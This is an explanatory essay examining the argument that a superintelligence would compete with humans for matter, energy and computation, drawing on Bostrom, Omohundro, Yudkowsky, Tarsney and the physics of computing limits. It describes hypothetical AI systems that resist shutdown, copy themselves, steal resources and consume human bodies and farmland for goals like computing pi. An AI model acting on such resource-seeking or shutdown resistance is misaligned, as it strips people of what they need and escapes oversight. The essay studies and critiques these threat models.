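# Superintelligence and competition for matter and energy

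## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

A number of philosophers and AI researchers argue that a superintelligent agent would compete with everyone else for matter, energy and computing power, whatever its goals. They reason that almost any project goes better with more material and energy, that the supply is limited, and that an agent far more capable than its neighbours could take what they use. The neighbours might be humans, other AI systems or, in the very long run, other civilisations. Most of the literature is about AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a post-human agent, meaning a descendant of humanity altered enough to have similar powers.

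A machine whose only aim is to compute the decimal digits of pi would never finish, because pi has no last digit, and every extra processor would let it reach further digits sooner. Processors need silicon, metal and electricity, and the machine could draw material and energy for them from farmland, power stations and human bodies, which currently serve other uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will* and adds that such a machine might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded the most digits, and stop as soon as it expected more digits from a world without them. A machine whose only aim is to prove a hard theorem would have much the same reason to acquire resources until it found the proof.

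An AI could take the matter and energy people need without hating them, much as a builder can drain a marsh without disliking frogs. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since around 2000, as saying that to an indifferent AI, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". According to the same passage, a benevolent agent who wanted to fill a galaxy with happy beings would need matter and energy too, so an appetite for resources is no sign of bad intentions. The important question for the agent's neighbours is whether it gives any weight to their claims. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an indifferent machine would have a reason not to leave people alone, since the living world contains a great deal of usable energy.

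### Terms

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including planning and engineering. It values its final goals for their own sake and pursues its instrumental goals because they help achieve the final ones. For example, an agent whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi might pursue processors as an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. Bostrom discusses five candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Resources here are matter, usable energy, space, time and computing hardware, to the extent that they widen what an agent can do. Most of them are rivalrous, meaning that one agent's use of them prevents another's.

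Much of the argument models the agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives every outcome a numerical score, called its utility. For each plan, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose the pi machine's utility is just the number of digits it computes, and it can either compute one trillion digits for certain or take a gamble with an equal chance of three trillion or none. The gamble averages 1.5 trillion digits, so the machine takes it.

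The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, argued that a real system has reason to behave like this because any other way of choosing leaves it open to waste and exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro expected a machine able to rewrite itself to look for flaws of this kind and remove them. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by leaving some incoherence in place, and saves the effort of removing it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many arguments in this area take the model for granted, and that it may not be obvious that artificial agents fit it.

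### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is his answer to a common first reaction to the pi machine, that a mind clever enough to take over a planet would see that digits of pi are not worth it. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

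The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. These skills do not settle which ends to have. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts would never by itself give the pi machine a reason to stop. Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's view. Even if some moral truths would move every fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, gives the example of an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips in bulk, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning.

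All this concerns what is possible, and critics have questioned the step from possible to likely. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses people who worry about AI of proving the modest claim that intelligence can exist without good motives, then relying on the much bolder claim that we should expect almost no relation between the two. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and dismisses the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips as "highly unrealistic", arguing that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

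The first criticism seems right, and Bostrom concedes part of it in a footnote, where he says the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. But even the modest claim means we cannot infer that a system would leave us our share just because it is very intelligent. Whether real systems would lack the relevant concern depends on how they acquire their goals, and opinions on this differ sharply. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that present systems understand what people want. It is weaker evidence about what would motivate a far more capable system, because a system can describe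 a value accurately without acting on it, as the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect.

### The five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Usable resources are limited and rivalrous.
2. More of them would help an agent to achieve almost any final goal.
3. A sufficiently capable agent would pursue them, and would not stop at some low limit.
4. It would do better by taking what others use than by trading with them or leaving them alone.
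5. An agent that arrived early could do this before anyone was able to stop it.

The conclusion is that other agents lose access to matter and energy, possibly including what they need to stay alive.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but someone can accept premise 2 without accepting premise 3 or 4. Bostrom defines instrumental convergence in a single sentence that goes from certain things being useful to many intelligent agents being likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a third, stronger one, that agents would pursue these things to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help Thorstad with all sorts of aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

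The argument needs some version of both premises 1 and 2, because without scarcity nobody loses anything when another agent takes more, and without usefulness there is no general reason to take more. Premise 2 does not have to hold for "almost any" goal, though. If half of all possible goals gave an agent no use for extra resources, a single agent with one of the other goals could still cause the whole problem, provided that somebody built it and nobody could restrain it. Premise 3 can be weakened in the same way. If the premises are weakened, the argument's defenders can no longer use it to predict what a superintelligence picked at random would do, so they need evidence about the goals that actual systems are likely to have.

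Even if premise 4 is false, a milder conclusion could still hold. An agent that respected what others already held might be the first to claim whatever was unclaimed, which is nearly all matter and energy. Humans would then keep the Earth, for example, but lose the chance to use the rest of the solar system.

Premise 5 is about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could then become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level with no rival able to oppose it. If no agent gets such a lead, there may be several strong agents, which is not obviously better for the weak. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligences that had agreed to divide the reachable resources among themselves would not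 want to give newcomers a share.

Losing premise 5 does weaken premises 3 and 4. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might lose a fight with humanity also has less reason to start one, since it may gain more by cooperating. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a related result formally. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but questions how well it predicts behavior, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is therefore strongest when one agent is far ahead. Bostrom acknowledges this, writing that a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals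 faces strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument, which Thorstad restates in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build agents that share our aims than agents that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the agents that don't share our aims will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument is partly a forecast about technology and the people who build it. The argument about resources starts from a capable agent that already exists, and is meant to explain why it would want what other agents have.

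### Where the argument came from

A standard AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, with the suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned more generally about programs that pursue goals and make themselves more and more powerful. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

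Yudkowsky (2001) tells the Riemann story more fully in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where the AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky observed that some subgoals are "convergent" across many possible goals, but concluded that they were "not a killer problem". He argued that people want the hypothesis solved as part of something larger, which includes being alive to hear the answer, and that an AI intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would notice that doing so defeated the purpose. The disaster would happen only if the designers were foolish enough to make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal. Yudkowsky also saw that once an agent achieves a goal that nothing can undo, the goal gives it no further reason even to go on existing. This is an early form of the objection that some goals need only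 a limited amount of matter and energy.

Omohundro turned the scattered remarks into a theory. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he derived four drives (efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity) and expected the drive for resources to promote "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The lecture on that paper gave the example of a chess robot that, if built without great care, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources to play more chess.

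Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but no urge to do it. His 2012 paper also combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis and extended it well beyond the Earth, arguing that an unopposed superintelligence would have reasons to keep acquiring resources without limit. In a footnote, he adds that humans may or may not be threats, but "they certainly constitute physical resources".

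By 2025 Yudkowsky was no longer as calm as he had been in 2001. He and Soares now argue that current methods can leave an AI with any of an enormous variety of goals, which researchers can neither predict nor shape well, so the sensible designer of the earlier text no longer controls the outcome. An AI with open-ended goals would prefer a universe it did not have to share, and they describe the danger as "not malice, but indifference". In defence of premise 4, their *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that an AI could nearly always find something more efficient than humans for whatever it wanted done, and that it would probably not care about people even slightly. Lawfare's review of the book objects that the argument depends on questions they have not settled, including how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and whether a hostile one would win.

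The theorem in Minsky's story, the Riemann hypothesis, has now been proved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced on November 20, 2026 that he had found a proof together with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Yudkowsky called this result the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof was found without destroying the solar system, but that offers limited reassurance. The machine in the story had the proof as its only aim and the power to seize whatever might help, while Claude was working with a mathematician on a problem that existing computers could handle. The pi machine is now the better example, because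 no amount of hardware would let it finish.

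## Matter, energy and computation as limited resources

The pi machine would never finish its task, but it would get further with more matter and energy. A computer stores each bit, a 0 or 1, as the state of a physical object, such as the charge on a capacitor or the orientation of an atomic nucleus. It needs matter to hold its memory, energy to change the contents, and somewhere to send the waste heat. Physicists have worked out the most computing that a given amount of matter and energy could support. Premise 1, that usable resources are limited and rivalrous, rests partly on their results.

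### Landauer's limit and Lloyd's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit has a minimum price in energy. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states of the memory turn into one. The basic laws of physics never merge two states of the world in this way. The information about the old value therefore has to go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The least heat that an erasure can release is

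kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*. One joule, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for more than 10²⁰ erasures. In surroundings half as warm, it would pay for twice as many.

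Present computers use far more energy than the minimum, though estimates of how much more differ widely. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put it at a billion times the minimum. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, say a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation, which is only about 35,000 times the minimum. The two estimates probably measure different things, since a single multiplication on a chip takes thousands of transistor operations, and the chip also uses energy to move data.

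There is a limit on speed as well. A quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, inferred that a computer can perform at most

2E/πħ

operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors makes no difference, because each of them then runs proportionally slower. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer could manage about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

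Probably no one will ever build a computer that uses all of its energy to compute. Nearly all of that energy is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would turn the computer into a plasma at around a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. For ordinary solid matter with one bit stored on each nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram.

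The formula also needs extra assumptions to cap computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system whose overall state changes so gradually that it passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many steps the computation has. The longer the computation, the faster the system runs relative to its energy. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that a cap requires further limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. This affects which resource runs short more than whether one does. An agent that can't fit more bits into the space it has will need more space, and more matter to fill it.

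### What the Sun could pay for

Dividing power in watts by Landauer's limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit gives the maximum number of bits that can be erased per second. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. The IEA puts data centres' share of the world's electricity use at 1.5%, so the whole world used an average of about 3.7 terawatts. Including fuel for heating, transport and industry, humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts.

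| Supply | Watts | Bit erasures a second at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10³¹ |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10³³ |
| Sunlight that meets the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

The Sun gives off almost 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. About one part in 2.2 billion reaches Earth, and nearly all the rest escapes into space unused. An agent with a Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could collect most of the Sun's power.

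Steady growth could quickly use up even a supply this large. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If that rate continued, they would need all the electricity the world now generates after about 27 years, all the sunlight that hits the Earth after 95 years, and the Sun's whole output after about 230 years. Growth is very unlikely to stay at one rate for two centuries, but the calculation shows that "there is plenty for everyone" is a weak reply to premise 1 if even one party keeps growing exponentially.

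### Reversible computing

The table assumes that a computer uses energy to erase information, but in principle a computer can avoid nearly all erasures. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 how to do any computation without erasing intermediate results. The machine keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards through the record until its memory is as it was at the start. No two states merge, so Landauer's argument does not apply. Lloyd compares the energy to a loan, which the machine takes from a battery, uses for a logical operation and then returns.

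Reversible computing saves energy but uses more of other resources. In Bennett's original method, the record grows with the length of the computation, so a long calculation that would otherwise need little memory can need a great deal. Condon, Doty and colleagues report in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) that later methods use less memory but take more time, and that it is still an open question whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both memory and time.

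Reversible hardware is also more energy-efficient when it runs slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy use to a quarter. Two slow chips could then do the work of one fast chip with half the power. If the pattern continued, a hundred chips at a hundredth of the speed would do the same work with a hundredth of the power, but this would require manufacturing a hundred times as many chips.

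Every real machine makes errors, and correcting them uses up blank bits, which must eventually be erased. Reilly and Lloyd show that the number of blank bits needed grows in proportion to the length of the computation, at roughly ε log(1/ε) bits per step, where ε is the chance of an error in each step. With one error in 10¹⁵ steps, the machine would need to erase only about one bit every 20 trillion steps. That would save a great deal of energy, but a machine that ran forever would still need an unlimited supply.

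If an agent mastered all this, matter could limit it more than power does, since slow processors and large memories take a lot of atoms to build. The Sun contains more than 99% of the solar system's mass, so the agent might come to see the Sun mainly as building material.

Reversible chips are at an early stage. Vaire's Ice River, which engineers tested in August 2025, was the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Reversible logic could become useful long before ordinary chips get near Landauer's limit. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on designing reversible circuits, notes that such a circuit loses the full energy of an electrical switching event when it erases a bit, so avoiding erasures becomes worthwhile about a million times sooner than Landauer's formula alone would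 suggest. Condon and colleagues still judge that these devices are not ready for widespread use.

### The limit on all future computation

An agent that spread beyond the solar system would find far more matter and energy, but still a finite amount. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much energy an agent could ever gather in one place. They assume that a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, will keep driving galaxies apart ever faster. Beyond a certain distance, which cosmologists call the horizon, everything recedes faster than light and nothing sent from there can ever reach the agent.

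One imagined collector is a shell of self-replicating machines that expands at almost the speed of light, converts the matter it meets into radiation and beams the radiation home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, so the collector could draw on only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of space would also stretch and weaken the radiation, leaving on average an eighth of its energy. The collector would therefore receive about one sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules if the cosmological constant alone drives the expansion. Allowing for the matter in the universe today would roughly double this figure.

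Krauss and Starkman convert the energy into bits by dividing the simpler, undoubled figure by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at the lowest useful temperature. An accelerating universe has such a temperature because its horizon gives off extremely faint radiation, and keeping a computer colder than that would constantly use energy. The result is 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole of the future. If processing power kept doubling at the historical pace of computer chips, it would reach this limit within about 600 years.

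Krauss and Starkman's limit on computation depends on the cosmology. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion increases over time, the limit is much lower and computing early is better. The limit also applies only to an agent that wants its results in one place. An agent that let distant colonies compute without reporting back could use matter that Krauss and Starkman leave out, but it could send colonies only to the reachable universe, which is also finite. In both cases, whatever one agent uses comes out of a total that nobody can increase.

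### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, so an agent might try to get more computation from its energy by cooling its computers. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the physical minimum, but it works at −269°C. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from there into a warm room. This cancels out the saving, so the minimum total energy depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up.

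An advanced civilisation might dump its waste heat into the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 3 kelvins and cools as the universe expands. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the same energy will support more computing later. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that we see no aliens because older civilisations are aestivating, or sleeping through a period that is too warm for them. In about 1.4 trillion years the background will reach its final temperature of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth would then support more computing than the whole observable universe could now.

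Sandberg and colleagues don't expect any civilisation to get the full bonus. Close to the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster (a large grouping of galaxies) would need about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. In their more realistic scenario, the civilisation computes at 10⁻⁸ kelvins, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years, and performs about 10⁹³ erasures in total. Reversible computing would not remove the limit, because the civilisation would still have to erase bits to correct errors and prepare new memory.

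Two years later Charles Bennett, the inventor of the reversible method, replied together with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), they argue that the civilisation does not need to send its disorder, or entropy, into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of things that are out of balance with one another, such as hot stars and cold dust, and these can absorb entropy. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasing of bits and put the entropy into the cold one, until the two reach the same temperature. Each bit erased uses up one bit of this imbalance, whatever the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

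Putting heat into one cold place can be better than putting it into another. In an example from Condon and colleagues, a single particle in a cylinder stands for a bit, with the top half meaning 1 and the bottom half meaning 0. Pushing a piston down to the middle erases the bit, because the particle is then certainly in the bottom half. If the push is slow enough, letting the piston back up slowly returns all the work. Erasing a bit therefore moves entropy without necessarily wasting anything, provided that the agent keeps control of the place where the entropy went. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel object to using the open sky because nobody can get anything back from it.

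They agree that a civilisation would benefit from waiting if it had only a store of heat at one uniform temperature and the sky as a colder place to release that heat. By their formula, a store at 300 kelvins allows about ten times as many erasures when the sky is at 0.3 kelvins as when it is at 3. But this situation would arise only once the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every imbalance in that matter. Until then, it could keep making new imbalances by walling off parts of the sky and letting the rest cool.

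The reply seems right about the thermodynamics. The case for waiting depends on there being nowhere else to put entropy, and at present there are many places to put it. Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised the original argument fairly. The critics warn that their own model leaves out features of real background radiation that could undermine both sides' conclusions.

Both sides of the dispute give an agent a reason to take control of resources early, so the dispute matters less to its neighbours than one might expect. On Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's view, the agent would expand first, then wait and leave machines on guard, which might stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes. It would not need to hurry to put out the stars, since a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass in its lifetime. People on a planet could perhaps survive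 next to such an agent for billions of years, as long as their civilisation stayed small. On Bennett and colleagues' view, the agent would start consuming resources straight away. It would also want cold, inert matter that is otherwise useless, because this can be used to build walls around parts of the sky, and they call the cooling of the universe an additional incentive to take as much of it as possible.

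### What is scarce in 2026

None of these limits affects anyone building computers today. On Reilly and Lloyd's figures, a perfect transistor would do about 35,000 times as much with the same electricity as a present one, so an AI good at designing chips might get much more computing without taking resources from anyone. But the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, and a user whose needs grew at that pace would exhaust a 35,000-fold improvement in about eleven years.

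Chips, memory, power connections and places to put them are currently in short supply. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity, but sees bottlenecks in the near term. AI computing alone draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic has held that record, with the capacity of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts and its cost at $35 billion.

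The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly in response to demand. Broadcom shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Kauf (2026) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* that the capital spending of five technology companies, most of it on data centres, now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. Five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

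### Which resources are rivalrous, and when

Chips and power lines are rivalrous today. A processor working for one user can't do another user's work at the same time, and the stock of processors is fixed from week to week. Over a few years, factories can make more, so anyone able to pay and willing to wait can get some without leaving others with less than they had. Designs, proofs and software are not rivalrous even in the short run, since copying them takes nothing from the original owner.

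The surface of the Earth is different, because nobody can make more of it or of the sunlight that falls on it. Humanity uses only about 1/8,500 as much energy as that sunlight supplies, but forests, crops and oceans depend on the rest. Waste heat sets another limit. If fusion plants generated even a few per cent as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun, all of it would end up as heat and the planet would get noticeably warmer for everyone. At the growth rates above, competition over these limits could begin within a century, or much sooner if a superintelligence could build faster than people can.

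Sunlight that misses the Earth is rivalrous only in that two collectors can't catch the same ray, so there is enough for everyone while collectors are few. Competition would begin when someone tried to capture nearly all of it, and the Earth's share would be less than a billionth of the total. The matter in other galaxies is even farther away, and the expansion of space carries it out of reach only over billions of years.

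Premise 1 is therefore true, but it does not by itself explain why a conflict should happen soon. The physical limits are so far above present use that an agent with some patience could grow for a long time on resources nobody is using. It would have little reason to want the chips, power stations and land that people are using now unless it was in a hurry or feared that a rival would expand first.

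## Why more resources would help almost any goal

Agents who share a limited supply compete for it only if they have a use for more. Premise 2 is that nearly all of them would. The basic reason, which Omohundro gave in 2008, is that every computation and physical action takes some space, time, matter and usable energy. He concluded that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*).

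### The resource drive

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the example of the chess robot from Omohundro's earlier lecture, whose utility is the number of games it wins against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money, which could buy chess books and pay tutors. Because its utility function covers only chess, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking into other people's computers or robbing a bank. Omohundro expects such a system to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", but does not work out when one of these methods would work better than another.

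The robot would also try to get resources quickly, because the earlier it gets a resource, the longer it can use it, and whoever reaches a resource first can keep everyone else out. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expects such systems to explore space and try to reach each new region first.

Omohundro expects the robot to become efficient. Finding a better search algorithm would use resources once and benefit the robot for as long as it ran, and the robot would move resources between its parts until an extra unit added the same expected utility in each. This efficiency would not reduce its demand for resources, because if a better algorithm lets a joule win two games instead of one, the robot has twice as much reason to get the next joule.

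According to Arbital, an agent would use every joule it could get if, for every plan, there were a better plan that used one joule more. The pi machine clearly meets this condition. A machine whose only aim is to keep a button pressed might meet it too, because it could always build another fortress around the button or store more energy for repairs. If its chance of success were already 99.9%, the energy of one more star might raise it to 99.99%. An agent with a small, bounded task and a built-in penalty for affecting the rest of the world would not meet the condition, but Arbital argues that someone would have to build such an agent deliberately.

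The same Arbital entry argues that agents would acquire resources only if doing so helped them more than anything they could do without acquiring them. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is better than not getting there, but it is a bad plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400. The entry considers it plausible that a strategy as broad as "acquire resources" beats the alternatives, but much less plausible that a narrow one such as "mine them with pickaxes" does. For the same reason, premise 2 is easier to defend than premise 4, which names a particular way of getting resources.

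### Acquisition without limit

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have reason to seek far more resources than it needs to run its mind, because advanced technology would make resources both more useful and easier to acquire. People usually want far more than they need to stay alive, and he attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates and influence. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without these social motives would need only enough hardware for its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world.

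An agent with mature technology could turn generic matter and energy into almost anything, so raw materials would help with more goals than they do now. Uranium was no use to a hunter-gatherer, and iron ore is little use today to someone trying to prove a theorem. Such an agent could build computers to run its own mind faster and for longer, or to simulate whole civilisations. It could also make backups of itself and defences against attack. These projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of matter and energy.

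Self-replicating probes would let an agent gather more materials with little effort. The agent would have to build and launch only one successful probe, because the probe and its descendants would make copies of themselves from whatever they found. When getting more takes so little effort, it can be worthwhile even if the benefit is small.

Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. The arrangement of matter around other stars makes no difference to its goal, but the agent could turn that matter into computers that work out better ways to use the planet, and into stronger defences around it. Each new computer or fortification would add less than the one before, but acquiring the materials would also keep getting easier, so the agent might never stop. Bostrom makes a similar argument about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps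 checking its count.

This argument holds only if the downside of launching another probe falls at least as fast as the benefit. If the benefit falls almost to nothing while each launch still carries a small risk, the agent will eventually stop. Bostrom says only that the process "might well continue indefinitely", which seems to be as strong a claim as the argument supports.

An impatient agent might still keep gathering resources. Suppose it values a benefit a century away at half as much as the same benefit today, and each probe returns resources a century after launch. A probe is then worth sending if it returns more than twice the resources used to send it. The same is true of a probe launched in 100 million years, because the wait reduces the present value of the resources used and the resources returned by the same factor. A very impatient agent would never send the first probe, but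 an agent that did send it would not stop later out of impatience.

Bostrom limits the conclusion to a superintelligent singleton with technology that lets it expand using few resources. An agent without that technology may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and one that starts late may find everything already claimed. He also notes that a singleton that isn't sure it will stay united might avoid inventions that would make a break-up more dangerous. Self-replicating probes look like such an invention, since distant colonies could turn into rivals. This should especially worry the agent that cares only about its home planet, because it wants the colonies mainly for protection.

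### What "almost any goal" means

Testing whether more resources would help almost any goal requires a way to count goals. Arbital suggests writing each goal as a computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that scores outcomes, and discarding the programs that would be too slow to plan with. A strategy is convergent if it is part of the best plan for at least 90% of the remaining goals. The entry calls the 90% threshold arbitrary and relies on intuition to judge how the count would turn out.

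Tarsney avoids counting by looking for something that would help every agent that has preferences. Suppose a situation has three possible outcomes. An agent can favour one of them, which gives that outcome a 60% chance and the others 20% each. With more energy, it could raise the favoured outcome's chance to 80%, leaving the others with 10% each. The extra energy therefore helps any agent that prefers some of the outcomes to others.

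Tarsney proves that a resource helps an agent with almost any goal if it lets the agent adjust, at least slightly and in any direction, every mix of outcome probabilities it could already bring about. The agent can start from the best mix it had before and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it gains unless it scores all outcomes equally.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the theorem has consequences for behaviour, because an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for more options. But Tarsney concedes that applying the theorem to money, energy or computing power involves "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices nearly always close some options while opening others.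 For example, an agent that burns a forest for fuel no longer has the forest.

Another difficulty is what it means for resources to "help" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and expresses doubt that the accounts philosophers have offered can support the frightening conclusions. Bostrom's definition refers to raising the chance that a goal is realised, but extra processors leave the pi machine's chance of finishing at zero. They help only by raising the expected number of digits. This sense of "help" is clear for an expected-utility maximiser, which is what the formal models assume the agent to be. It is less clear what helping would mean for an agent that no utility function describes well.

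### A model with regions and resources

Tarsney's theorem is about an agent's own options and doesn't cover what happens to a place where somebody else lives. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model built to answer that question.

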